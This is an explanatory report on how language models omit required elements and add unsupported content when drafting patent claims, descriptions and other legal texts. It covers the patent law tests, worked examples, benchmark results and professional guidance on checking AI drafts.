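# Omissions and unsupported additions in patent claims and other long legal documents written by language models

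## What must a patent claim contain, and what counts as an omission or an unsupported addition?

Language models that draft patents, contracts, case summaries and technical records leave out required content and add plausible but unsupported content. The source is whatever the model drafts from, such as an inventor's disclosure, a contract brief or a transcript. An omission is required content that the source contains and the output lacks. An unsupported addition is content in the output that the source neither states nor implies.

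Patents make the best test case because patent statutes and patent office manuals specify what a claim must contain and what counts as support for it. Many inventors already use AI for first drafts, according to the law firm guide FRKelly's *2026 EPO guidelines five changes every patent applicant should know*. The guide describes a hypothetical start-up whose AI-written application looks comprehensive but adds technical features that were never part of the invention and omits essential details. The applicant is responsible for such a draft and can't use AI as an excuse. The European Patent Office (EPO) reinforced that position in its 2026 guidance, according to the law firm Mathys & Squire (2026).

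### The parts of a patent and of a claim

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. In return, the owner publishes a description of how the invention works, usually with drawings. The abstract is a short summary for people who search patent databases. The claims are numbered sentences at the end that define what the owner can stop others from doing. The description must support them, and the abstract cannot lawfully supply anything the description lacks. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Can Large Language Models Generate High-quality Patent Claims?* when they criticize earlier researchers for generating claims from abstracts for simplicity.

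*PatentEval* (Zuo, Gerdes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the structure of a claim with a lighted pencil, an example from a World Intellectual Property Organization training document. Claim 1 opens with a preamble, "A lighted pencil", which names the kind of thing claimed. The transitional phrase "comprising" follows, and then two claim elements, "a pencil shaft" and "a light attached to the pencil shaft". A claim element, also called a feature, is one component, step, property or relation that the claim recites. The attachment can also be counted as a separate element, since a pencil sold with a loose light in the same box would have the shaft and the light but not the relation between them.

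The transitional phrase determines whether a claim covers products with parts beyond those listed. "Comprising" allows additional parts, so a rival's lighted pencil with an added eraser still falls within the claim. "Consisting of" limits the claim to the listed parts, so the same pencil would fall outside it. A model that swaps one phrase for the other changes the scope of the claim without adding or dropping any element.

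Claim 1 is an independent claim because it stands alone. Claim 2 is a dependent claim that covers the lighted pencil of claim 1 with the light "removably attached" to the shaft. A dependent claim includes everything in the claim it refers to and narrows it, so an error in claim 1 carries over into every claim that depends on it.

The choice between "a" and "the" also matters. The claim introduces "a pencil shaft" and later refers to "the pencil shaft", and the first phrase is the antecedent basis for the second. If a drafter deletes the first phrase, the second has nothing to refer to and the scope becomes unclear. Such faults are common in human drafts. *PEDANTIC* (Knappich, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,215 reasons that American examiners gave for finding claims unclear in applications on language processing, and 36% concerned antecedent basis.

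### Why every extra element costs protection

Under the all-elements rule, a product infringes a claim only if it has each element the claim recites, or an equivalent of that element. A pencil with a glued-in light infringes claim 1 but not claim 2. If the drafter had written "removably attached" into claim 1, the maker of the glued version could sell it without infringing any claim in the patent, since claim 2 includes everything in claim 1.

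An unneeded limitation is an element that the source supports but that narrows an independent claim unnecessarily. Checking the claim against the description will not reveal the problem, because the description contains the element. The harm appears years later, when a competitor avoids infringing the claim by leaving that element out.

However, a claim with few elements is easier to invalidate, because a claim lacks novelty if a single earlier product or document shows all of its elements. A good independent claim recites only enough elements for the invention to work and to differ from what already exists.

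### The legal tests for a missing element

In Europe, Article 84 of the European Patent Convention (EPC) requires claims to define the matter for which the applicant seeks protection, and to be clear, concise and supported by the description. Examiners apply the article through the EPO's *Guidelines for Examination in the European Patent Office* (2026), in force since 1 April 2026. Under the Guidelines, a claim that omits an essential feature fails the requirements of both clarity and support. The EPO's *Essential features* section requires a claim to make technical sense and to define all the essential features clearly. The claim must include any feature that the description explicitly presents as essential. Under the EPO's *Independent and dependent claims*, a claim to a particular embodiment, meaning one version of the invention, must also include the essential features.

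A feature is essential if it is necessary for the technical effect that solves the problem the application sets out to solve, according to the Guidelines' test reproduced in xepc.eu's *Definition of essential features*. A feature that contributes nothing to that solution is not essential, however often the application mentions it. The essential features should in particular include those that distinguish the invention from earlier technology, according to the case law in xepc.eu's *Indication of all essential features*. From here on, "essential element" means an element without which the claimed invention would not solve its stated problem.

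Worked examples in the annex to the same chapter, also on xepc.eu, show that an omission can be as small as one wrong or missing limit, which a check for missing components would not catch. One claim covers a process for making a compound C by reacting A and B for 5 to 15 minutes at 100°C. The claim includes all the substances, a temperature and a time, but the description states that the reaction needs at least 10 minutes to complete, so the lower limit is wrong. In another example, the invention is meant to reduce the volatile propellant in an aerosol and solves its problem only if the propellant stays below a certain level, but the claim sets a minimum of 15% propellant by weight and no maximum.

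In US patent law, Section 112(a) of Title 35 requires a written description of the invention and enough teaching for a skilled person to make and use it. The second requirement is called enablement. Section 112(b) requires claims "particularly pointing out and distinctly claiming" what the inventor regards as the invention, a requirement called definiteness. Knappich and colleagues explain that, since the Supreme Court's 2014 ruling in Nautilus v. Biosig, a claim is indefinite if it fails to inform skilled readers of its scope "with reasonable certainty".

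Neither paragraph mentions essential elements. The link comes from the Manual of Patent Examining Procedure (MPEP), the handbook of the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO). Its section 2172.01, within USPTO's *Subject Matter Which the Inventor or a Joint Inventor Regards as The Invention*, deals with claims that omit matter "disclosed to be essential to the invention". Depending on the facts, an examiner may reject such a claim because

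- the application does not enable it,
- the written description does not support it,
- it is indefinite, or
- it does not claim what the inventor regards as the invention.

Essential matter can be an element, a step, or a necessary structural relationship between elements. The manual includes a stock paragraph for USPTO examiners to use when a claim omits an essential component or step.

The examiner has to show that the applicant treated the matter as essential, and a rejection of the last kind can fail without that showing. In *Ex parte Robertson* (2017) the appeal board reversed a rejection because the examiner had not identified where the application called the missing elements essential. In *Ex parte Mehta* (2002) the rejection stood because the applicant's own brief had argued that nothing would protect the exposed metal surfaces without an inert coating, which the claims did not require.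 Features that the description calls preferred or illustrative are not essential, and broad passages that omit a feature are evidence that it is not critical.

Perhaps for that reason, examiners seldom raise the objection. Only 148 of the 9,215 rejection reasons that Knappich and colleagues collected, or 1.6%, concern omitted essential elements or steps. This figure is weak evidence of how often human drafters make the error, because it covers only first rejections under section 112(b) in one technical field, and the same fault can also lead to a rejection under 112(a). A language model also sorted the reasons into categories, and a manual check of 27 found that it had categorized 19 correctly.

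### The legal tests for unsupported content

Under the American rule, every element of a claim needs express, implicit or inherent support in the application as originally filed. The support need not be literal, because the application is read as a person skilled in the field would read it. According to the manual's chapter on enablement, a patent "preferably omits, what is well known in the art", and USPTO examiners judge the teaching together with that common knowledge. Article 84 similarly requires the description to support European claims.

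Both systems then bar the applicant from adding new content to the application after the day of filing. Article 123(2) EPC forbids any amendment that takes the application beyond its content as filed, and 35 U.S.C. 132 forbids any amendment that introduces new matter into the disclosure. Wiki Law School's *MPEP 700*, a wiki version of the American manual, states that the applicant may amend a defective application but "may not add new matter".

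If a model drafts a patent application from an inventor's notes and invents a component, that component becomes part of the application once it is filed. The examiner compares the claims with the description, never with the notes, so the invented component looks supported. Only someone on the applicant's side who has the notes can catch it. Murgitroyd's *EPO guidelines for examination* explains that, since decision G 1/24, European examiners must always use the description to interpret the claims, even where the claim language seems clear. A definition that a model made up in the description can therefore change what a claim covers.

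Whether anyone can still repair an error depends on where it sits and when someone notices it.

| Error | Repair before grant | Repair after grant |
|---|---|---|
| Essential element missing from the claim but present in the description | Add it to the claim | Narrow the claim; both systems have procedures for this |
| Essential element missing from the whole application | None; only a new application with a later date | None |
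| Unneeded limitation in an independent claim | Delete it, if the application as filed discloses the invention without it | Europe: none. United States: reissue, if the owner applies within two years of grant |
| Unsupported addition already in the claim at filing | Delete it, on the same condition | The same as for an unneeded limitation |
| Unsupported addition that came in by amendment | Delete it | Europe: usually none. United States: reissue within the same two years |

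A new application with a later date is a poor remedy, because whatever others have published in the meantime counts against it. The European entries in the last column come from Article 123(3) EPC, which forbids any amendment after grant that widens protection. Deleting an element widens the claim, which creates what patent lawyers call the inescapable trap. An owner whose granted claim contains an element unlawfully added by amendment can neither keep it, because of Article 123(2), nor delete it, because of Article 123(3).

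An omission from a claim is often easy to fix if the description is complete, but an omission from the description cannot be fixed. Unneeded limitations are easy to remove before the patent is granted and hard to remove afterwards.

### How a language model produces a draft

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Its initial training adjusts it to predict the next token well across a vast body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular task, such as descriptions paired with claims. Decoding turns the probabilities into text by picking one token, adding it to the sequence, and having the model compute again. This process does not by itself check the draft against a list of required elements or against the source. Even in the patents that Jiang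 and colleagues used for training, which they had limited to short descriptions, a description averaged about 5,500 tokens, a set of claims 970 and an abstract 133. Researchers who check a draft afterwards often test for entailment. A passage entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the passage is. For example, "the light is removably attached to the shaft" entails "a light is attached to the shaft", but the second does not entail the first.

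### Three sets and three rates

The legal tests reduce to a comparison of three sets of elements. R is the set of required elements, those the claim must recite. S is the set of elements that the source supports. O is the set of elements that the output recites. Writing |X| for the number of elements in a set, and X \ Y for the members of X that are not in Y:

- omission rate = |R \ O| / |R|
- unsupported-addition rate = |O \ S| / |O|
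- unneeded-limitation rate = |(O ∩ S) \ R| / |O|

Coverage and factuality are two common scores related to these rates. Coverage, the share of the required content that the output contains, is one minus the omission rate. Factuality, when measured against the source, is one minus the unsupported-addition rate. If the source supports everything in R, each element of the output is required, unneeded (supported but not required) or unsupported, and the shares of the three types add up to one.

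The unneeded-limitation rate applies only to independent claims, since a dependent claim exists to add something. This rate is needed because a model could score perfectly on the other two by copying the whole description into claim 1. The claim would omit nothing and add nothing unsupported, but it would be so narrow that hardly any product could infringe it. Padding also lowers the unsupported-addition rate. If two of a draft's ten elements are unsupported, the rate is 20%. Adding ten supported but unneeded elements makes the claim worse and leaves both unsupported elements in place, yet the rate falls to 10%.

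S should contain every element that the source discloses in any version of the invention, at the level of generality at which the source discloses it. Most automatic checkers use something like entailment instead, which can be too strict or too lenient a test of patent support. It is too strict for a description that reads "the pencil may include a clip". This does not entail that the pencil includes a clip, but it does support a claim to a pencil with one, because the applicant has disclosed that version. Entailment is too lenient when a description's only means of fixing two boards together is a nail. A nail is a fastener, so the description entails that a fastener joins the boards. But an amendment from "nail" to "fastener" would normally fail in Europe, where amended content has to follow directly and unambiguously from the application as filed, because the broader word covers screws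 and rivets that the applicant never disclosed.

### A worked example: the pole-vault rack

Jiang and colleagues print one reference claim, the human-written standard for scoring, beside two drafts by Llama-3, an open model that Meta released in 2024. The model wrote one draft from the patent's abstract and the other from its description. The invention is a training frame for pole vaulters that hangs by hooks from a pull-up bar. The athlete rests both shoulders against the frame's uprights and swings the legs up until the body is upside down. A trainer can help by pushing on a bracket at the bottom.

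Jiang and colleagues kept only applications that had led to a patent, but the "gold" reference claim they print is claim 1 of the application as first published, *Pole Vault Swing-Up Rack*. The patent office granted a somewhat narrower version. The count below uses the published claim, because the drafts were compared with it, and treats each component, property and relation as a separate element.

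| Element of claim 1 as published | Draft from the abstract | Draft from the description |
|---|---|---|
| Frame body | present | present |
| Frame generally rectangular, with a long dimension | missing | present |
| Pair of vertical uprights | present | present |
| Uprights run along the whole long dimension | missing | present |
| Upper crossbar | missing | present |
| Upper crossbar perpendicular to the long dimension | missing | present |
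| Lower crossbar | missing | present |
| Lower crossbar perpendicular to the long dimension | missing | present |
| Pair of hooks | present | present |
| Hooks fixed near the upper crossbar | missing | present |
| Hooks extend from the back of the frame | missing | present |
| Push bracket | present | present |
| Bracket fixed near the lower crossbar | missing | present |
| Bracket extends from the back of the frame | missing | present |

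The abstract-based draft recites "upper hooks" and "vertical uprights" without the word "pair", which is not counted as an omission here. It adds six elements. Three are purposes: the hooks are for hanging the rack from a bar, the bracket is for assisting the kick, and the uprights are for keeping the athlete's body in front of a vertical plane. The other three are foam padding, a rubber coating, and the condition that the padding and coating cover the parts that touch the athlete.

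The description-based draft includes all fourteen elements and adds six. It requires the push bracket to be generally perpendicular to the frame. It also requires two foam pads, one around each upright. Each pad has to start close to the bottom crossbar, run along half the frame's length or more, and have a rubber coating around it.

The published application supports all of these additions. The bracket is "preferably" perpendicular, and the rack "may also include" the foam pads, which a rubber coating "may surround". The human drafter also claimed these features, but in dependent claims, with the perpendicular bracket in claim 2, the foam pads in claim 4 and the rubber coating in claim 6. The additions are therefore unneeded limitations, and neither draft contains an unsupported addition.

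| | Draft from the abstract | Draft from the description |
|---|---|---|
| Elements recited | 10 | 20 |
| Omission rate | 10 of 14 (71%) | 0 of 14 (0%) |
| Unsupported-addition rate | 0 of 10 (0%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| Unneeded-limitation rate | 6 of 10 (60%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |

Jiang and colleagues judge that the description-based draft includes all the essential features in precise wording. They are right about coverage, but the draft gives much weaker protection than the human claim. A competitor could copy the rest of the rack without infringing the draft claim by leaving the steel uprights bare, or by using pads that have no rubber coating or that extend less than half the frame's length. The pads seem to come from the application's summary section, which gives the content of claim 1 nearly word for word and then describes the preferred bracket, the pads and the coating. The draft follows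 the same order but skips some of the detail in between.

The other draft's 71% omission rate is measured against the whole application, but Llama-3 received only the abstract. The abstract contains none of the ten missing elements, such as the crossbars, the rectangular shape and the back side, and the draft includes all four required elements that the abstract does contain. The omissions therefore result from the choice of the abstract as the source. An omission rate is hard to interpret without knowing what text the model was given.

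These rates also depend on how finely the claim is divided into elements. If only components count, R for the same claim shrinks to six (frame, uprights, two crossbars, hooks, bracket), and the same abstract-based draft misses two of them, or 33%. Rates from two studies are comparable only if both divide claims into elements in the same way.

### Who decides what is required

So far R has been the claim as filed. The patent as granted in April 2018, *Pole vault swing-up rack* (2018), has a longer claim 1. It requires the upper crossbar to be "substantially coplanar" with the uprights, and the hooks to open toward the lower crossbar so as to hang the frame from a horizontal bar. Applicants usually accept such limits when an examiner cites earlier devices, which presumably happened here. On the same fine count, R grows to seventeen elements. The description-based draft, which omitted nothing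 from the filed claim, now omits three of the seventeen (18%). The abstract-based draft scores slightly better, because the purpose of hanging from a bar was an unneeded limitation under the filed claim but is a required element of the granted one.

No drafter, human or machine, could have known at filing which of these limits the examiner would want. The coplanar crossbar is also hard to check automatically. The word "coplanar" does not appear in the description, so the support is presumably in the drawings or in what a skilled reader would infer from them. A checker that reads only the text could well mark this element of a granted claim as unsupported.

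The parent patent in the same family, *Pole vault swing-up rack* (2017), contains the applicant's third list of required elements for the same steel frame. Claim 1 covers a process for training an athlete, and its required elements are the rack and the steps of hanging it up, gripping the bar, placing the shoulders against the uprights and kicking the legs upward. The applicant obtained no claim to the rack itself in that patent.

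A drafter may deliberately leave an element out of an independent claim. For example, the application presents the push bracket as a main component, but an athlete who trains alone can rest the lower end of the rack against a second horizontal bar instead. A drafter might therefore argue that the bracket is not necessary to the simpler training movement that the application promises, and leave it for a dependent claim. The patent would then also cover competitors' racks that have no bracket. But it would be easier to challenge on the basis of earlier devices, and an examiner might point to the summary section, which describes the bracket without the word "preferably". A comparison with the published claim would count the bracket and its two relations as omissions, three elements out of fourteen, even though a patent attorney might consider the draft the better claim.

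The EPO's training material leaves room for such choices. When the description seems to limit the invention to a feature that the claims don't require, and nothing suggests the feature is essential, the EPO lets the applicant fix the mismatch by either broadening the description or limiting the claims. Zuo and colleagues go further and call claim writing a strategic choice that depends on economic and other outside factors and is "not as a whole automatable". Whether or not they are right about automation, measurement is difficult because only S and O can be read off documents, with some care over generality and drawings. R has to come from someone who has decided what problem the invention solves, what earlier devices already show, and how much risk of invalidity the owner will accept in exchange for a broader claim.

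## How often do models make these errors when they draft patents?

Published tests give only a rough answer because most researchers grade the quality of the drafts instead of counting missing and invented elements. In studies from 2024, patent professionals found that language models usually wrote a sound first claim when they had the full description, but the later claims often missed features, repeated one another or added nothing. Newer models receive higher grades.

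### Labelled errors in abstracts and single claims

Zuo and colleagues took 400 granted American patents from 2017 and 2018 and gave models two tasks: write an abstract from the claims, and write the next claim after seeing the first one, two or three. A patent lawyer with more than 15 years of experience and a doctoral student then compared 416 pairs of outputs and labelled the errors. The pairs compared a model's output with either another model's output or the human text. Most came from human necessities and physics.

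The typology has seven error types for abstracts. "Incomplete coverage" means the abstract omits an essential part of the claims. "Irrelevant content" and "contradictory information" are unsupported additions. In the example of incomplete coverage, the claimed system chooses which version of a webpage to show a visitor based on the visitor's device, a goal such as higher sales, and records of how people used each version. The faulty abstract mentions only the device.

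There are 19 error types for claims, and most concern form, such as numbering, punctuation or antecedent basis. "Irrelevant matter introduction" corresponds to an unsupported addition, but no type corresponds to a missing element. This fits the task, because nothing fixes in advance what the next dependent claim must add. The task also encourages additions, because the models were given the earlier claims but not the description, and had to produce a further limitation without it. In one example, the input is a claim to a carrying case for an e-cigarette, with a charger, a liquid reservoir and a pump. The generated claim adds "a secondary storage compartment", although the input didn't show whether the patent disclosed one.

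The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 made no errors in the abstracts. Among the open models, size seemed to affect the kind of error. (The number in a model's name is usually its size in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training.) Llama-2-7B and Falcon-7B made grammatical mistakes and invented content, while the larger Llama-2-70B and Falcon-40B more often failed to cover the invention's scope. A much smaller model, which could read only 512 tokens at a time, overlooked essential components and added false information.

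On the claim task, GPT-3.5, Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-70B and an older patent model called PatentTransformer added no irrelevant or false content. Llama-2-13B, both Falcon models and the patent model PatentGPT-J sometimes did. The Llama 2 models also tended to restate earlier claims in different words. Zuo and colleagues show the share of each error in a bar chart but give no percentages.

Human drafters omit things too. When a human-written abstract was judged worse than a model's, the usual reason was incomplete coverage. Zuo and colleagues suggest that some drafters leave out keywords on purpose to make a patent harder for rivals to find. They also point out that applicants who amend claims during examination often leave the abstract unchanged.

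### Whole claim sets written from descriptions

Jiang and colleagues, whose pole-vault example appears above, tested models on 1,311 American patents filed in 2017. Because expert time is expensive, a licensed patent attorney and a patent engineer graded different models' versions of a sample of only eighty claims. On their scale for completeness of essential features, 3 to 4 means significant gaps, 5 to 6 means most features are present with minor omissions, and 7 to 8 means almost all are present.

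| Model | Completeness (0–10) | Overall quality (0–10) | Average number of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.0 | 4.6 | 19.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.0 | 4.8 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on claims and abstracts | 5.1 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on claims | 5.3 | 5.6 | 14.5 |
| GPT-4 (April 2024 version) | 5.4 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 5.6 | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| Mixtral-8×22B | 5.6 | 5.3 | 11.7 |
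| Mixtral-8×7B | 5.7 | 5.2 | 13.0 |
| Human reference claims | – | – | 11.4 |

No model reached 7 for completeness. In Jiang and colleagues' figures, GPT-4 trails three open models on completeness, although they write that it leads on every human criterion. Its lead comes from clarity, consistent terms and correct links between features. GPT-4 wrote little more than half as many claims as the human drafters, which left less room for the features the drafters had put in dependent claims.

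The completeness grade covers the whole claim set, so it reveals little about claim 1 alone. The experts found no errors in most first claims. Jiang and colleagues think this is because descriptions often contain the independent claim word for word, so the model only has to find it and copy it. Automatic scores also drop after claim 1. On ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, GPT-4 scored 48 on first claims and 30 on the rest, and Llama-3-8B scored 52 and 34. An error-free first claim can still give weak protection. For example, the description-based pole-vault draft required foam pads and a rubber coating, which a competitor could leave out.

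The dependent claims were much weaker. Llama-3-8B wrote claims that referred to an earlier claim but added no feature, turned parts of a device into steps of a process, and sometimes repeated the same claim several times in a row. As a result, it covered the fewest features even though it wrote far more claims than the human drafters. Fine-tuning on 2017 patents largely stopped it from turning device parts into process steps and reduced the number of claims that added no feature, but it still repeated claims. When the researchers trained the model on abstracts as well, it sometimes wrote claims that the description did not fully support. GPT-4 did not repeat itself, but it included some features that did not help distinguish the invention.

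The prompt's wording may account for part of these results. The standard prompt only told the model to write claims. A longer version also asked for all essential features, unambiguous language and consistent terms. It raised GPT-4's word overlap with the reference claims (ROUGE-1, the share of single words in common) from 53 to 60 and Mistral-7B's from 49 to 60, but barely changed the scores of the Llama 3 models. Jiang and colleagues report no expert grades for the new drafts, so it is unclear whether the longer prompt reduced omissions or only made the wording more similar.

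### Descriptions written from claims

With other tools, an attorney supplies the claims and the model writes the description. In *AutoSpec*, Shea and Yu (2025) tested three such systems on the same 25 biotechnology patents and had patent attorneys grade the 75 resulting descriptions on scales from 1 to 5. Their own system, also called AutoSpec, splits the job into sections and looks up technical terms on the internet. The other two were GPT-4o, prompted section by section, and their reconstruction of an earlier system called Patentformer.

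| System | Coverage of the claims | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Patentformer (reconstructed) | 1.96 | 2.84 |
| GPT-4o | 3.84 | 3.92 |
| AutoSpec | 4.32 | 4.04 |

The coverage grade is closer to an omission rate than the other grades here, because a 3 means about half of the claim content is covered and a 5 means all of it is. If a 1 means none is covered and the steps are even, the omission rates would be roughly 76% for Patentformer, 29% for GPT-4o and 17% for AutoSpec. These estimates are very rough. The two attorneys both graded five of the patents, and their grades agreed only slightly (a Kendall's tau of 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none).

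The factual accuracy scale has no such anchor, since a 3 means only "occasional issues". AutoSpec scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on this scale, but the difference was not statistically significant. To keep the invention secret, AutoSpec searches the internet for single terms without the surrounding claim, which can return material on the wrong subject. In one set of claims, "scaffolding" meant the core structure of a molecule, but the search returned material about construction, and a passage on building scaffolds ended up in the description. Patentformer tended to invent figures and parts of the claims.

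An evaluation of the original Patentformer shows that a quality score can reveal little about unsupported additions. Mudhiganti, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Patentformer*, asked one experienced patent writer to score thirty outputs from 0 to 100, and legal quality scored close to the maximum. Their printed example, about earphones that recognize gestures, includes the statement that a "gesture prediction engine" may train the machine learning model. The input, a claim feature and a list of component names, does not specify what trains the model. By the definition used here, that is an unsupported addition, and a reader could easily miss it.

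### Full applications from inventor-style notes

A patent drafter normally starts from an inventor's informal notes, not from finished claims or a finished description. *Benchmarking Patent Drafting from Inventor-Style Disclosures* (Jiang, Sun and Goetz, 2026) tests this situation with a dataset called Dis2Pat. Jiang also led the 2024 study. Real notes are confidential, so the researchers had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite 9,433 granted patents as plain-English disclosures. Each disclosure covers the problem, the core idea, how the invention works, what is new about it, its benefits and its optional variants. The patents averaged 11,207 tokens and the disclosures 1,196. Patent professionals checked 100 of the disclosures and gave them 9.8 out of 10 both for avoiding invented content and for keeping essential details.

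Models then wrote applications for 943 test patents. An LLM judge (a language model prompted to score another model's output) compared their claims with the granted ones. Its "scope" score comes closest to measuring coverage, because it reflects whether the draft captures the core of the granted patent's independent claims.

| System | Scope | Clarity | Legality | Overall (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
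| GPT-4o | 67.8 | 72.7 | 71.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.8 | 81.2 | 78.6 | 80.9 |
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 95.1 | 92.3 | 91.1 |
| Patent-MAF | 84.6 | 90.2 | 85.2 | 86.7 |
| Patent-MAF without the manager | 83.8 | 86.4 | 82.5 | 84.2 |
| Patent-MAF without fine-tuning | 82.8 | 82.9 | 79.1 | 81.6 |
| Patent-MAF without the polisher | 83.8 | 84.7 | 79.9 | 80.1 as printed; the three scores average 82.8 |

Patent-MAF, the researchers' own system, combines several copies of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba that a law firm can run on its own computers. A "manager" sorts the disclosure into material for the claims and for the description. Two "drafters" write those parts separately, and a "polisher" then makes the terms and style consistent without adding technical content.

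GPT-5 scored 18 points higher than GPT-4o on scope. GPT-4o's claims shared so few words with the references (a ROUGE-1 of 25, against 54 for GPT-5) that they were probably very short, which may explain part of the gap. GPT-5's lead over Patent-MAF comes mostly from form, since the two are only 1.2 points apart on scope.

Removing parts of Patent-MAF likewise affected form more than content. The scope score fell by 0.8 points without the manager or the polisher, and by 1.8 without fine-tuning. The researchers call the polisher the most important part, reporting that its removal lowered the overall score by 6.6 points. However, if the correct overall score without the polisher is 82.8, the drop is 3.9 points, and fine-tuning matters more.

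The system can also omit a technical feature if the manager misses it in the disclosure, because the drafters then never receive it. The polisher cannot restore the feature, because it checks whether the claims and the description agree, and they still agree when both lack it. Jiang and colleagues describe this failure in the Dis2Pat paper but do not count how often it happened.

Patent experts also compared pairs of drafts for 60 of the test patents, looking at the first independent claim and selected passages of the description. They preferred Patent-MAF to three open models in most cases on completeness, clarity, legality and consistency. They preferred GPT-5 to Patent-MAF more often than the reverse on completeness, clarity and legality, and the two were even on consistency. Many comparisons were ties.

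Dis2Pat is a limited test of omissions and additions because the researchers deliberately made its disclosures complete. GPT-5-mini wrote the disclosures with access to the granted claims, so they probably included whatever the final claims required. A real inventor may forget to mention the temperature at which a reaction works, or may not realize that it matters, and a good attorney would ask. Dis2Pat does not test whether a model would ask, leave the gap, or fill it with a plausible number.

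The other limit is that none of the scores measures whether the disclosure supports the details a model adds. The human-written descriptions average about 9,500 tokens, eight times the length of the disclosures, so a model that writes near that length has to take much of the detail from the drawings or from its general knowledge. The experts checked whether the description supported the claims, but the same system had written both. An invented component that appears in both would pass that check, and it would also pass a patent examiner's.

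### From grades to error rates

A grade of 80 for completeness could describe a model that drops one element in five from every claim, or one that writes four perfect claims and then a useless one. An attorney would need to repair the first model's claims line by line every time, but only check the second model's work for the occasional bad draft. Grades also mix how often an error occurs with how much it matters. Only an element-by-element count, like the one for the pole-vault rack, gives an error rate.

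The grades also go out of date quickly. GPT-5, the newest large model in these studies, came out in August 2025, and AI companies have released much stronger models since. The 2024 results in particular are better evidence of which kinds of error to look for than of how often a current model makes them.

### Errors in filed applications and legal proceedings

Some errors have reached patent offices. IPKat's *Use of AI in the patent industry* (2025), a blog post by Rose Hughes, describes an Australian application, AU2023233168A1. Its background section includes the words "As of my last knowledge update in September 2021", followed by a statement that the writer has no access to later patents. Evidently nobody proofread the text, but such carelessness is older than language models. Hughes also cites a granted American patent that still contains a drafter's note asking the inventor whether a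 passage is correct.

Hughes argues that the greater danger is fabrication that looks believable, such as made-up experimental data in an example. The Australian case doesn't show how common that is, because only a leftover phrase revealed that a model had been used. More AI-written drafts will probably appear. Speight (2025) reports in *Misuse of genAI to draft patents is 'a big concern'* that the head of the AI committee at CIPA, the British patent attorneys' institute, sees a growing number of new clients arrive with AI-drafted descriptions.

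Most of the other documented cases involve legal arguments, not patent texts. An American judge fined patent lawyers $12,000 over AI-generated court filings, according to ip fray's *Patent lawyers slapped with $12,000 fine for AI-generated submissions*. Bird & Bird's *As the case may or may not be* recounts a British trade mark appeal of June 2025 in which both sides had used AI carelessly. Hood's *Likely to confuse* (2026) describes several British cases from 2025 in which parties relied on decisions that did not exist or did not support their argument.

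All of these are unsupported additions, probably because outsiders can detect those more easily than omissions. Anyone can look up a citation, but noticing that a claim lacks an element from the inventor's notes requires access to the notes, which stay confidential. The lack of public scandals about omissions is therefore no evidence that they are rare.

### What patent offices and professional bodies require

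The US patent office's 2024 guidance does not ban AI drafting tools or impose a general duty to disclose their use, but nearly every filing needs a human signature, according to Steptoe's *AI Can Draft Your Patent. It Can't Sign It*. A practitioner who signs accepts a duty to review the document, and relying on an AI tool's accuracy does not count as a reasonable check, according to the National Law Review.

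USPTO's *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools in Practice* (2024) warns that unverified AI output can lead to "critical misstatements and omissions". Crowell & Moring's *USPTO Embraces AI Tools in New Guidance* adds that practitioners must make sure nothing important is missing, and that they may have to disclose that AI drafted the claims.

According to Murgitroyd, applicants in Europe are responsible for AI-assisted content, including invented references and misrepresentations of earlier technology. The professional body for European patent attorneys, epi, has similar rules for its members. Gray (2026) points out in *AI in IP Risks and Safeguards for IP Professionals using GenAI* that members cannot use AI as an excuse for "errors or omissions" and must check whatever it produces. They should also find out the client's wishes before using such a tool. epi's committee opinion,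 *Opinion from PCC on Interpretation of the Guidelines on AI*, advises against blanket permission, because the client may not know how much the attorney then uses AI.

These duties are easier to meet for additions than for omissions. An attorney can find additions by tracing each statement in the draft to its source. To find omissions, the attorney has to search the inventor's material for anything the draft left out, which takes nearly as much understanding of the invention as writing the claims. According to IPKat, epi tells its members to be ready to explain to clients that checking may cancel out the time saved.

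Commercial incentives may not reduce unneeded limitations either. Steptoe describes a patent firm, Fearn Legal, that refunds the cost of a full application if the examiner allows no claims. The refund protects clients against outright refusal but not against unneeded limitations, which usually make a claim easier to get allowed.

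## Do the same errors appear in other legal and technical documents?

Language models also omit required content and add unsupported content when they work with court judgments, contracts and clinical notes. Studies differ on which error is more common, partly because researchers look for errors in different ways.

### Court judgments

*TriBench-Ko* (2026) tests 13 models on Korean court work with 1,414 yes-or-no items. For each item, a model reads a judgment, a complaint or a statement of facts and decides whether a given statement about it is correct. The tasks are summarizing a judgment, choosing relevant earlier cases, identifying the legal issues, and linking evidence to the claims it is meant to prove. Some false statements contain invented cases, statutes or facts to test for hallucination, while others leave out legally necessary content to test for omission. Three Korean attorneys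 reviewed the items. The models don't write any text themselves, so the scores measure how well they notice errors, not how often they would make them.

The scores below are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect statements. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Hallucination | Omission |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 0.933 | 0.533 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.889 | 0.470 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.883 | 0.508 |
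| gpt-4o | 0.843 | 0.487 |
| kt-midm-2.0-base | 0.833 | 0.614 |
| Mean of all 13 models | 0.715 | 0.450 |

Weaker models answered yes to almost everything, so their low omission scores may only reflect a bias toward yes. That doesn't explain the result for gpt-5.4, which answered yes about half the time. Its balanced accuracy on the omission items was 58%, where guessing would give 50%. The sample is small, with 180 omission judgments per model.

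The models did worst at noticing that a list of earlier cases was incomplete. Their average accuracy was 33%, compared with 76% for always giving the more common answer. A list that contains only relevant cases probably looks correct even when an important one is missing.

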